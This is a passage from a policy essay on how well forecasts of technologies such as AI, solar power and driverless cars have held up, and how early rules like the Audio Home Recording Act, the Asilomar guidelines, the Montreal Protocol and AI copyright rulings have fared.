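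The IEA says its scenarios describe what would follow from the policies governments had adopted or announced, and are not forecasts. That describes the method fairly, but many people used the scenarios as forecasts, and those who did so for 2024 were wrong by a factor of about ten. Forecasts of technology are usually far too optimistic, according to *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, which lists computers and mobile phones among the large exceptions. Solar panels are another exception.

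Forecasts of driverless cars have been too optimistic, which is the more common error. In 2016 John Zimmer, a founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of its rides within five years, and in 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but neither happened.

Driverless taxis now exist on a commercial scale. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened its service to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) that Waymo's cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. But on 11 November California barred the cars from freeways after several of them entered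 a construction closure, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips nationwide. It was still operating on city streets a week later.

New Space Economy advises forecasters to separate five claims: that a technology is feasible, has been demonstrated, is in operation, has been widely adopted by customers, and has large economic effects. People who said in 2016 that cars would soon drive themselves were nearly right about the demonstration. Zimmer was wrong because he predicted adoption, which also depended on regulators, costs and how many cities engineers could prepare for.

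### Forecasts of AI

The best evidence on AI comes from the 2022 tournament on extinction risk, whose participants included forecasters with very good records on earlier questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. Four of the 38 were about AI's performance on tests, and on all four AI did better than most participants expected.

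| What AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

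Four surprises in the same direction count less against the forecasters than four separate mistakes would, because a single mistake about the general speed of AI progress would produce all of them. That mistake was still large, since on average the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology. Across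 all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Neither individual participants nor the group's median forecast beat a simple program that extended the current trend. Accuracy on the 38 questions was also almost uncorrelated with participants' views about long-term risks, so a government can't use the results to decide whether to believe the people who put the chance of extinction at 3% or those who put it at 0.38%.

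Forecasters have continued to underestimate some abilities since then. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert surveyed gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. A 60% chance over 15 years is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% a year, so the experts correctly thought AI would probably do this but expected it much later.

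These successes were part of a wider increase in solved problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, ranked open problems by how often mathematicians' papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a full year was four. Counterexamples, which can sometimes be found by searching through enough cases, made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

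The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizons went out of date even faster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published in June, reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May and asked how long a task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR estimated 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. By November, Kinniment and colleagues had measured horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. That figure uses METR's usual 50% success rate, so it isn't comparable with the panel's forecast, but it is above the 24 hours that Cotra had guessed for the end of the year.

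*METR time horizons now 10x/year*, written early in 2026, predicted that growth in time horizons would return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027, once AI companies were spending a large share of their computing power on training by trial and error. In November 2026 growth was still about tenfold a year, but the prediction also covers 2027.

Forecasts of AI can also be too high. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, forecasters expected models to solve close to 90% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, by the end of 2025. The score was 72% when they made the forecast and finished the year near 80%. Epoch's analyst thought the arguments for 90% were sound and was puzzled that the forecast was wrong.

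The June survey also asked about artificial general intelligence, defined as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their valuable tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert put the chance of such a system before 2100 at 80%, and expected it in 2050 if it came at all. Superforecasters said 2047. An 80% chance that it comes, with even odds of 2050 or earlier if it does, implies about a 40% chance by 2050.

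These dates look late given the test results, and the panel answered before the autumn's mathematical results. But a system that can prove theorems and write software wouldn't meet the definition if it were worse than a good lawyer or nurse manager at the parts of their work that need judgement. The record on tests is a reason to expect the panel's dates to move earlier, but it doesn't show by how much.

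### Do abilities come early and economic effects late?

Many people who follow AI think that it passes tests sooner than forecasters expect but changes the economy later than they expect. There is good evidence that it passes tests early, at least since 2022 and for tasks with answers that a computer can check. This is probably because developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easiest when a computer can check them. According to Newsroom America's account of METR's update, this training has driven the gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to do where success is vague or slow to appear. In the same update, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, which did not surprise Kapoor, one of the critics of extinction estimates.

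A test score may also overstate or understate what a model can do elsewhere. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay from August 2026, argues that benchmarks reliably show which model is better but not how much better. A small gain in score could reflect a huge gain in ability, or the reverse. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes people who share METR's chart of software tasks as evidence that AI will soon replace a large share of office workers.

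Business use of AI has grown more gradually than its test scores. Fortune reported in December 2026 that a quarter of US businesses use AI, based on Census Bureau surveys, though more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. In a Gallup survey covering the third quarter, 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and only 16% used it daily. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, and that this share had not grown.

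These figures show that the effects are still limited. They don't show whether the effects are late, because that depends on what forecasters predicted. The tournament's questions about the economy, such as the share of adults in work and the share of US output from software, won't have answers until 2030. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions with what happened and found them significantly less accurate about the effects of a technology than about the technology itself. That fits Mullins's low score for economic forecasts. But neither result means that effects usually arrive late, since a forecast can also be wrong by being too cautious.

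Solar power shows that a technology's effects don't always arrive later than forecast. Engineers had been making working panels for decades, but the IEA underestimated how fast people would buy them. A buyer can install a panel without reorganising a business, whereas a company that wants to profit from AI often has to change how its staff work.

A bank may take years to approve an AI system and retrain its employees, but a criminal who wants to attack the bank needs only access to the model. Slow business adoption, the main evidence for the view that AI is a "normal technology", is therefore weak evidence of how soon misuse will follow a new capability.

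### What the record justifies

The record supports wider ranges than forecasters usually give. Kahn and Wiener would not have misled readers if they had claimed to be right about half the time. Accurate ranges are possible even over long periods, at least for quantities with good historical data. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2021) used data from many countries to forecast up to 50 years ahead, with ranges that should contain the true figure 68% of the time. For economic growth, inflation and productivity growth, several of its models came close to that rate in the median country. Nobody has 50 years of data on AI time horizons, so forecasters of AI should widen their ranges further.

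Forecasts of what a technology will be able to do should also be separate from forecasts of its effects. In the payments example, the legislature put the chance that a developer builds the dangerous capability at 50%, and the chance that criminals then use it at 40%. Suppose the legislature concludes from the record that the first chance should be 90% and the second 20%. The chance of a shutdown falls only from 5% to 4.5%, so the rule looks about as good as before. But the case for waiting to see whether the capability arrives is much weaker, because waiting is now better only if a late rule would prevent more than 38% of the loss, instead of 30%. The legislature would have missed this change if it had asked only for the overall chance of a shutdown.

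Forecasting over a shorter period helps most when a quantity grows exponentially. Suppose time horizons could double every three months or every six. After one year they would be 16 or 4 times as long, a 4-fold difference. After three years they would be 4,096 or 64 times as long, a 64-fold difference. For other kinds of question the gain may be small. The psychologist Philip Tetlock said that in his study of political and economic forecasts, experts' accuracy declined towards chance five years out. Muehlhauser looked up the scores and found a smaller decline than he expected. On the study's own scale, the experts' forecasts accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes over one or two years, and about 13% over longer periods, mostly three to five years.

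A lawmaker who ignores a forecast of a new capability because forecasts are unreliable is in effect predicting no change. A program that always predicted no change would have done very badly on the four AI tests, although it did well in the tournament as a whole, partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen.

An unreliable forecast should get less weight, but still some. The payments rule is worth adopting if the capability is at least 25% likely. Suppose a company says it is 90% likely, and the legislature trusts the company no more than Kahn and Wiener, whose confident predictions came true 45% of the time. A 45% chance is still enough to justify the rule. Suppose instead that superforecasters say 10%, which is too low to justify it. On the four AI tests, superforecasters gave an average probability of about 10% to results that all happened. The legislature should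 therefore raise their figure. Four related questions are too few to show by how much, but the result may be above 25%.

The same scepticism applies to forecasts of benefits. A company that asks lawmakers to remove a protection because AI will bring rapid economic growth is making an economic forecast, and only 18% of the long-range economic forecasts that Mullins checked were right. The same doubt applies to the claim that AI will ruin the market for authors' books, which is also an economic forecast.

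## How have rules written in advance of a technology turned out?

A rule can be useless even if the forecast behind it was accurate, and one based on a mistaken forecast may do little harm if people can change it. Some rules that officials wrote before a technology or its harms arrived are now old enough to judge.

### The Audio Home Recording Act

In the 1980s electronics companies began selling Americans machines that recorded music digitally. Cassette copies got worse with each generation, but digital copies stayed almost perfect, so record companies feared that home copying would ruin their sales. *Alliance of Artists and Recording Companies v. DENSO International America* (Edwards 2020), a federal appeals judgment, describes the bargain that the music and electronics industries reached in 1991 and Congress enacted as the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Manufacturers had to build recorders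 that blocked copies of copies, and to pay royalties on recorders and blank media into a fund for the music industry. In return, nobody could sue the manufacturers or people who copied music at home for their own use.

*Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, says that the personal computer made the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it (Winter and Bullock, 2026). But Congress knew about personal computers and deliberately left them out after consulting the computer industry. The Act covered only machines whose recording function was designed or marketed mainly for copying music, and Congress replaced a broad legal term with a narrower one that excluded anything containing computer programs. The Senate's report on the bill still described it as "technologically neutral", meaning that it should also cover future audio recorders.

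The drafters did not foresee how easily people would soon store music on computers and send it over the internet. In 1998 the record companies tried to stop sales of the Rio, an early portable MP3 player. O'Scannlain (1999), in *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc*, held that the Act did not cover the Rio because it copied music from a computer's hard drive. A lower court had warned that any device could then escape the Act by passing music through a computer. O'Scannlain conceded that this might be true but wrote that the Act seemed "expressly designed to create this loophole". The Copyright Royalty Board (2017) announced that the 2016 royalties did not cover the cost of managing the fund.

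The record companies were largely right about the harm. US sales of recorded music fell by about half between 1999 and 2014, although economists disagree about how much of the fall was due to copying. The Act did little to prevent the harm because it regulated the wrong machines. The payments rule in the earlier example could fail in the same way. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the dangerous capability first appears in a kind of system the rule doesn't cover. The rule would then prevent 20% of the expected loss instead of 40%, and its expected benefit would fall from $2 billion to $1 billion, no more than its cost.

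### The Asilomar conference

In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine genes from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that the altered bacteria might escape from laboratories and spread disease. In 1974 a small group of American scientists called for a worldwide pause in such experiments. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for experiments they considered more dangerous. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, issued guidelines based on their work.

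The feared dangers never appeared. Donald Fredrickson, then the director of the NIH, thought the guidelines needed revision within six months. But he explains in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that they were "practically frozen" for two and a half years, because the NIH had promised frequent revisions without setting out a procedure for them. Opponents of the research therefore concentrated on how the NIH changed its rules. An environmental group sued to stop all the experiments, members of Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate them, and the health secretary's staff reviewed the new draft closely. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, debated a total ban at a televised meeting on the day the NIH issued the guidelines, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015).

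The revised guidelines took effect in January 1979. They exempted many experiments, loosened the rules for others, and included a procedure for changing the guidelines further or abolishing them. By about 1982 the NIH had handed most of the remaining oversight to universities and other local institutions.

LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served on the committee that oversaw the guidelines, wrote the foreword to Fredrickson's later memoir. He estimates that the rules delayed research by two or three years at most, and thinks the lack of a revision procedure did more damage than their initial strictness. Both men helped run the system, so they had reason to judge it favorably. Any delay also affected patients waiting for medicines made with the technique, such as human insulin, which US regulators approved in 1982.

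Fredrickson makes two criticisms that apply to other early rules. The scientists who wrote the guidelines consulted too few experts on infection, who could have told them that the weakened laboratory bacterium most of them used was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. Some of the information that later justified relaxing the rules was therefore available at the start. The restrictions also slowed research into how dangerous the experiments were, which could have shown that the rules were too strict.

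### The Montreal Protocol

Countries signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, before scientists had proved the harm it addressed, although the chemicals involved were decades old. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in it over Antarctica. When two dozen countries signed the treaty in September 1987, scientists had not yet agreed on what caused the hole.

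The first version of the Montreal Protocol required industrialised countries only to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the century and to stop increasing their use of halons, a group of chemicals in fire extinguishers. The treaty also required regular scientific reviews, and it let a two-thirds majority tighten the limits on any listed chemical for every member without a new round of ratification. Within months of the signing, scientists had strong evidence that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. In 1990 the members agreed to end the use of CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996 for industrialised countries. According to a 2022 United Nations assessment, the ozone layer should recover to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica.

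The Montreal Protocol was worded as specifically as the Audio Home Recording Act, since it listed individual chemicals. Members could add to the list, which kept the treaty from becoming obsolete. Some replacements for CFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the members agreed to cut those too. They also had an easier problem than most regulators, because a small number of companies made CFCs and several of them could sell substitutes.

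### Early internet policy

Choosing not to regulate a new technology also relies on a forecast. In its July 1997 framework for electronic commerce, the Clinton White House predicted that online trade could reach tens of billions of dollars by the turn of the century if governments left it mostly alone. It warned that rules, especially those naming particular technologies, would probably be out of date by the time they took effect. It thought electronic payments were changing too fast for timely rules and preferred to monitor experiments case by case.

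Americans bought about $28 billion of goods from online retailers in 2000, and US internet companies later dominated much of the world market. The Clinton administration called the principles "durable" in a later report, though it was assessing its own policy. Winter and Bullock also think the approach looks better in hindsight than the Audio Home Recording Act.

The framework did less well on privacy. It relied on companies to regulate themselves and promised to "reevaluate" the policy if they failed to protect people's data. In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, reported that self-regulation had fallen short and asked Congress for a privacy law. Congress had protected children's data in 1998, but 25 years after the framework it still had not passed a general privacy law. The White House had set no date for reconsidering the policy and no test for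 failure, so nobody had to act on the FTC's findings.

The policy also involved more law than the term "hands-off" suggests. In 1996 Congress had given websites broad protection from lawsuits over what their users post. Companies founded later came to depend on that protection, and Congress has found it very hard to change.

### How often are precautionary rules false alarms?

The second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) examined the claim, often made by critics of precaution, that regulators restrict many things that turn out to be safe. The first volume (2001) covered only cases where governments ignored a warning and people suffered. Its editors had asked industry for examples of unnecessary precaution but received none they considered suitable.

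For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched books, articles and websites and interviewed experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They counted a case as genuine only if a regulator had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence", that the risk did not exist. On the scale they used, that meant a confidence of 67% or more. They relied on reviews by bodies such as the World Health Organization where these existed, then on national agencies and academic journals. Their list divides as follows:

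| Verdict | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| The evidence was still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| The risk was real | 28 |
| No regulator had acted | 11 |
| Critics had considered only some of the risks | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 |
| The false alarm was genuine | 4 |

The real risks included damage to the ozone layer, which critics still called exaggerated in 1994. One of the four genuine false alarms was a US warning label on the sweetener saccharin, which causes cancer in rats by a mechanism that doesn't seem to matter in people. Another was the Food and Drug Administration's long reluctance to approve irradiated food.

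The other two were responses to predicted disease outbreaks, not restrictions on a technology. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a plant disease to return and destroy much of the crop. In 1976 the government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came. It had vaccinated about 40 million people when it stopped, after doctors reported 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. One adviser had suggested storing the vaccine until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, but officials thought distributing it would then take too long.

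Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" and that fear of them shouldn't stop governments from taking justified precautions. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox had already attacked their method when the study first appeared in a journal as *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), he argues that their criteria could label even a nonexistent risk as real. He says Hansen and his coauthors sometimes treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as facts, and disputed statistical links as proof of cause and effect.

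The result could also change depending on how the 32 uncertain cases turn out. If all of them proved harmless and regulators had acted on every one, there would be 36 false alarms and 28 real risks. The sample is a list of complaints, so the study measures how often the complaints were justified. Nobody knows how many precautionary rules there have been, or what share of them were mistaken.

The method is weakest for rules that stop a technology before anyone uses it. Evidence that a product is safe usually comes from people using it, so an effective ban would prevent anyone from collecting the evidence needed to classify the ban as a false alarm. Such a case might be listed as uncertain forever, which would be a serious gap in any study of rules on future AI capabilities.

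### Was nuclear power overregulated?

Critics of precaution often cite nuclear power as their main example. Winter and Bullock say that regulation arguably made it too expensive, and that cheaper nuclear power would probably have saved hundreds of thousands of people from dying of air pollution. In the United States, a 1954 law let private companies build reactors with a federal licence, several years before the first commercial plants opened. Officials hoped for very cheap electricity and feared a major accident. Regulators added many requirements in the 1970s, and more after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979.

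Hansen and Tickner do not accept nuclear power as a false alarm. They point out that the industry was in trouble before Three Mile Island. By September 1974 utilities had delayed 57 of 191 planned or unfinished reactors by a year or more, and 14 months later they had deferred 122 and cancelled nine. High inflation had made borrowing expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. The accident risk was also uncertain. A 1975 study put the chance of an accident like Three Mile Island at between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 per reactor per year. In a country with 100 reactors, that means one accident every 2.5 to 250 years on average.

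This shows that the 1979 accident didn't cause the industry's decline, but regulation may still have contributed to it. High interest rates hurt reactors especially because they cost so much to build, and critics say that regulation was one reason for the high construction costs. In 2020, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led by Philip Eash-Gates, found that safety requirements were one of several causes of rising US construction costs, along with falling productivity on building sites. South Korea regulated its reactors and still built them at falling cost, so how a country regulates and builds probably matters more than whether it regulates at all.

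Regulators could change the rules for nuclear plants, but for decades they mostly tightened them. Critics particularly blame a general standard that requires operators to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable". If a plant becomes cheaper to run, regulators can argue that more spending on safety has become reasonable. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider that standard as part of a wide revision of its rules.

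### The warning about mirror bacteria

In December 2024 Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in the journal *Science* against building mirror bacteria, which would be made of mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. People, animals and plants might have little defence against them, and the scientists feared an irreversible catastrophe. They thought building one was at least a decade away. They asked scientists not to try, and funders not to support the work, unless convincing evidence showed that it would be safe. Some of them, including Adamala, had worked towards creating such cells.

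The proposal to stop work on building mirror-image organisms resembles Asilomar, since scientists raised the alarm about their own field before any harm had occurred. It is stricter, because Asilomar allowed the work to continue under safety rules. It would probably also hold back less useful research, since nobody was close to building such an organism and the scientists did not ask for a halt to research on individual mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as medicines. Nobody can yet say how the proposal will turn out. Its supporters allow for new evidence, but the most direct evidence would come from building the organism, so they would have to rely on safer experiments to learn whether they were wrong.

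### What the successful rules had in common

The cases differ in how generally officials worded the rule, whether they provided for revision, and who suffered if the rule was wrong.

| Case | Wording | Provision for revision | Who bore the cost of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| US recombinant DNA guidelines, 1976 | Detailed | None until 1979 | Researchers and patients |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | List of chemicals | Regular reviews and binding votes | Mainly chemical makers and their customers, had the science been wrong |
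| Audio Home Recording Act, 1992 | Narrow definitions | None | Musicians and record companies |
| US internet policy, 1997 | Broad principles | Promise without a date | Internet users |
| US nuclear regulation | General standard and detailed rules | Possible, but mostly used to tighten | Electricity customers and people exposed to air pollution |
| Call against mirror bacteria, 2024 | One kind of organism | If new evidence shows it is safe | A few researchers, if the danger is not real |

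A rule can become outdated even if its wording is general. The Montreal Protocol's precise list lasted because members could revise it, while the general standard for radiation may have helped make nuclear rules stricter than necessary. Britain took a middle course on recombinant DNA. Fredrickson says the British adopted minimum rules and let them develop case by case, while American scientists wrote an extensive code. Broad terms also leave judges to decide much later what a rule covers. The UK's 1988 provision on computer-generated works now raises this problem for AI.

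A power to revise a rule is most useful when someone is required to use it. Congress could have amended the Audio Home Recording Act in any year, but the computer industry had strong reasons to resist. The Montreal Protocol required its members to review the science on a schedule, and no single country could block a tighter limit. Lawmakers can also settle some revisions in advance, for instance through conditional rules, which impose duties only once someone observes a stated capability.

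How soon a mistake is corrected depends partly on whom it harms. The 1976 guidelines burdened scientists every day, and they pressed the NIH to relax them. By contrast, internet users each lost only a little privacy, and people harmed by air pollution rarely knew that a different energy policy might have spared them. Even well-organised groups don't always succeed, though. The record companies never got the loophole in the 1992 Act closed, although they won other protections against online copying from Congress and the courts.

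Six cases can't establish any of this firmly. They are famous, usually because they went very well or very badly, and most are American. They also differ in many ways besides their rules. The Montreal Protocol, for example, might have failed without affordable substitutes for CFCs, however good its procedure for revision. Only the recombinant DNA guidelines and the call against mirror bacteria clearly came before what they were meant to control, while the others dealt with technologies that people already sold or used. And if scientists heed the warning about mirror bacteria, nobody may ever learn whether the danger was real.

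## How has copyright law treated predictions about AI?

People can already check some early predictions about computers and copyright. By the late 1980s, the United States and Britain had made opposite decisions about machines that could write or draw without a human author, though no such machines existed yet.

### Machines as authors

Congress wanted advice on works that people make with computers, among other things, and in 1974 it set up a body to provide it, the National Commission on New Technological Uses of Copyrighted Works (CONTU). In its 1978 final report, the commission compared a computer to a camera or a typewriter and called it "an inert instrument" that does only what a person directs it to do. It set aside the idea of AI that could create works by itself as too speculative. The United States kept its rule that an author must be human.

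Ten years later, the British Parliament legislated for the possibility that CONTU had set aside, a computer generating works without a human author. Section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats the person who made "the arrangements necessary" for such a work as its author, and the copyright lasts 50 years from the work's creation. Ministers said this would let people invest in future AI systems with confidence.

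Britain forecast the technology better than CONTU did, since AI systems now write and draw with very little human direction. But section 9(3) was meant to encourage investment, and there is little sign that it did. Investors have put far more money into AI in the United States, which offers no such protection. The two countries differ in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that the provision had no effect, but any effect must have been small.

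The general wording of section 9(3) has also become hard to apply. The person who made the necessary arrangements for an AI picture could be the company that trained the model or the customer who typed the request. In 2006 an English judge applied the section to images in a video game of pool and held that their author was the person who devised the game, not the player. That case doesn't settle the question for AI, because someone who writes a detailed prompt contributes more than a player who presses buttons. British law also protects only original works, and judges now look for originality in the author's own creative choices, which can't exist in a work without a human author.

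In March 2026 ministers proposed to abolish section 9(3)'s protection for wholly computer-generated works. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives two reasons. Copyright is meant to encourage human creativity, and nobody had produced evidence that the protection was still valuable. Works that people create with AI's help would keep their copyright. Section 9(3) rested on a mistaken prediction about investment, but the mistake did little harm, because few people seem to have relied on the section in 38 years.

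In 2019 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register the copyright in a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, naming his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its only author. The US Copyright Office refused, and the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in March 2025 (*Thaler v. Perlmutter*, 2025, Justia). Judge Patricia Millett found that Congress had written the Copyright Act for people. She pointed out that copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, that the author's widow or children can inherit certain rights, and that an owner has to sign to transfer a copyright.

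Thaler argued that the rule would discourage creative work. Millett answered that machines don't respond to economic incentives, and that people can still own what they create with AI as a tool. She accepted that somebody might one day build a machine that does respond to incentives, and gave the example of Data, the android in *Star Trek*, who is about as intelligent as a person. She wrote that Congress and the Copyright Office could deal with such machines "when they arise".

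The prediction made no difference to the result. Even an android as clever as Data couldn't be an author under Millett's reading, which depends on what Congress meant by "author" in 1976 and not on what machines can do. Congress would have to amend the Act to change that, which it can do in any year. Waiting does little harm in this case, because nobody owns the works that machines make by themselves in the meantime and the public can use them freely.

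Thaler asked the Supreme Court to hear the case (No. 25-449). Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, writing for the government in *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition*, urged the Court to refuse. They argued that no other appeals court had disagreed with the D.C. Circuit, and that Thaler himself had told the Copyright Office that no person made the picture. The Court declined to hear the case in March 2026, which leaves the D.C. Circuit's ruling in force but doesn't mean the justices agreed with it.

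Thaler's case also left open how much a person must contribute when they work with AI, which matters far more to artists. According to Sauer and colleagues, the Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that, with the technology of the time, prompts alone didn't give users enough control to make them authors. Unlike Millett's ruling, this conclusion depends on what AI systems can do, so the Office can revise it if new tools give users finer control.

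### Will AI crowd out human authors?

Disputes about harm to authors mostly concern fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on "the potential market for or value of" the work. Because the fourth factor includes potential markets, a judge may have to predict an author's future sales.

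In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued the owner of Facebook for downloading their books from pirate libraries and using them to train Llama, its language model. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in June 2025. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), a summary of the decision, sets out the three kinds of market harm that he considered:

- **Copies.** Readers might get the books from Llama instead of buying them. Chhabria rejected this because Llama didn't reproduce a meaningful amount of any of the books.
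- **Lost licence fees.** Meta might have paid to train on the books. Chhabria held that authors have no legal right to a monopoly over that market.
- **Market dilution.** Llama could help people produce huge numbers of competing books that copy nobody's words. Chhabria considered this theory highly relevant to AI cases and thought that authors would often win with it.

The authors lost because they had barely argued the third theory and had no evidence for it. Chhabria still predicted that AI could substantially reduce the market for typical romance and spy novels. He thought the effect would vary by type of book and that some famous authors might be unharmed. His ruling bound only the thirteen authors, and he made clear that others could make the argument with better evidence. A company also copies books again when it trains a new model, so authors who lost in 2025 for lack of evidence can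 still sue over later models once the harm is easier to measure.

Two days earlier, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup had rejected the theory. He wrote that Congress meant copyright to encourage original works, "not to protect authors against competition". He compared the authors' complaint to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well could lead to competing books. Alsup held that training on the books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over those copies.

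Chhabria rejected the comparison with schoolchildren because one person with a language model can produce countless books in a tiny fraction of the time a writer would need. Alsup's objection doesn't depend on the number of books. A perfectly accurate forecast of ruined sales would be irrelevant to fair use if Alsup is right, but it could decide the case if Chhabria is.

The Copyright Office had taken a position close to Chhabria's in a report that May. It read "effect" in the fourth factor broadly and thought the speed and scale of AI output posed a serious risk of diluting authors' markets. But *What History Can Teach Us About Copyright, AI, and 'Market Floods'* (Slater and Sinnreich, 2025) notes that the Office also admitted the theory was "uncharted territory".

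A court that accepts the theory still has to decide how much of the harm comes from the copying. Suppose that AI-written romances will cut a novelist's income by 30%. If a model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright books would have cut it by 25%, the unlicensed copying would cause only 5 percentage points of the loss. If the licensed model wrote so badly that it would have cut the novelist's income by just 5%, the copying would cause 25 points. An author therefore needs evidence about both sales and a model that may not exist.

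A ruling for the authors would not necessarily stop AI-generated books from flooding the market. A company that paid for every book it trained on could sell an equally good model, and its customers could publish just as many romances. Authors would receive licence fees, but these might be worth much less than the sales they lost.

By November 2026 the argument had moved to New York, where newspapers, publishers and authors are suing OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. People and groups not party to the case filed 56 written arguments, called amicus briefs. Of these, 29 supported the plaintiffs, 19 the companies and 8 neither side. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, reports that at least 44 of the 56 briefs discussed market dilution. Kang works for Authors Alliance, which favours broad fair use and filed a brief supporting the companies.

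The Association of American Publishers warned that a flood of AI-generated books would cost publishers revenue and make their books harder to find. Entertainment unions quoted an early OpenAI employee who had predicted that, as OpenAI's models improved, genre fiction writers would worry more about losing Amazon sales to them. The prediction is useful evidence of what people inside the company expected, but it is still one employee's forecast.

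Authors Alliance called dilution "ordinary competition". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, gave the example of readers who buy AI-assisted romances instead of Julia Quinn's *Bridgerton* novels. If the new books copy nothing from hers, Quinn has no right to keep them off the market. Authors Alliance also predicted that judges would extend the theory beyond AI, because "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it". For example, a studio might argue that software for making cheap animated films had diluted the market for its own films.

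These objections are about the law, so better sales figures wouldn't answer them. But if the New York court accepts the theory, the plaintiffs should be able to offer more than Chhabria's prediction. Publishers now have several years of sales figures from after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and could compare sales in genres where AI books have become common with sales in genres where such books are still rare.

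### Can a licensing market that doesn't exist yet be harmed?

Lost licence fees raise a different problem of prediction. Anyone who copies without paying deprives the owner of a possible fee. If that loss always counted as market harm, the fourth fair use factor would favour the owner in every case. American judges have dealt with this by counting only some licensing markets. In a 1994 case about Texaco scientists who photocopied journal articles, a federal appeals court in New York counted only those that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". The last category requires judges to forecast whether a market will develop.

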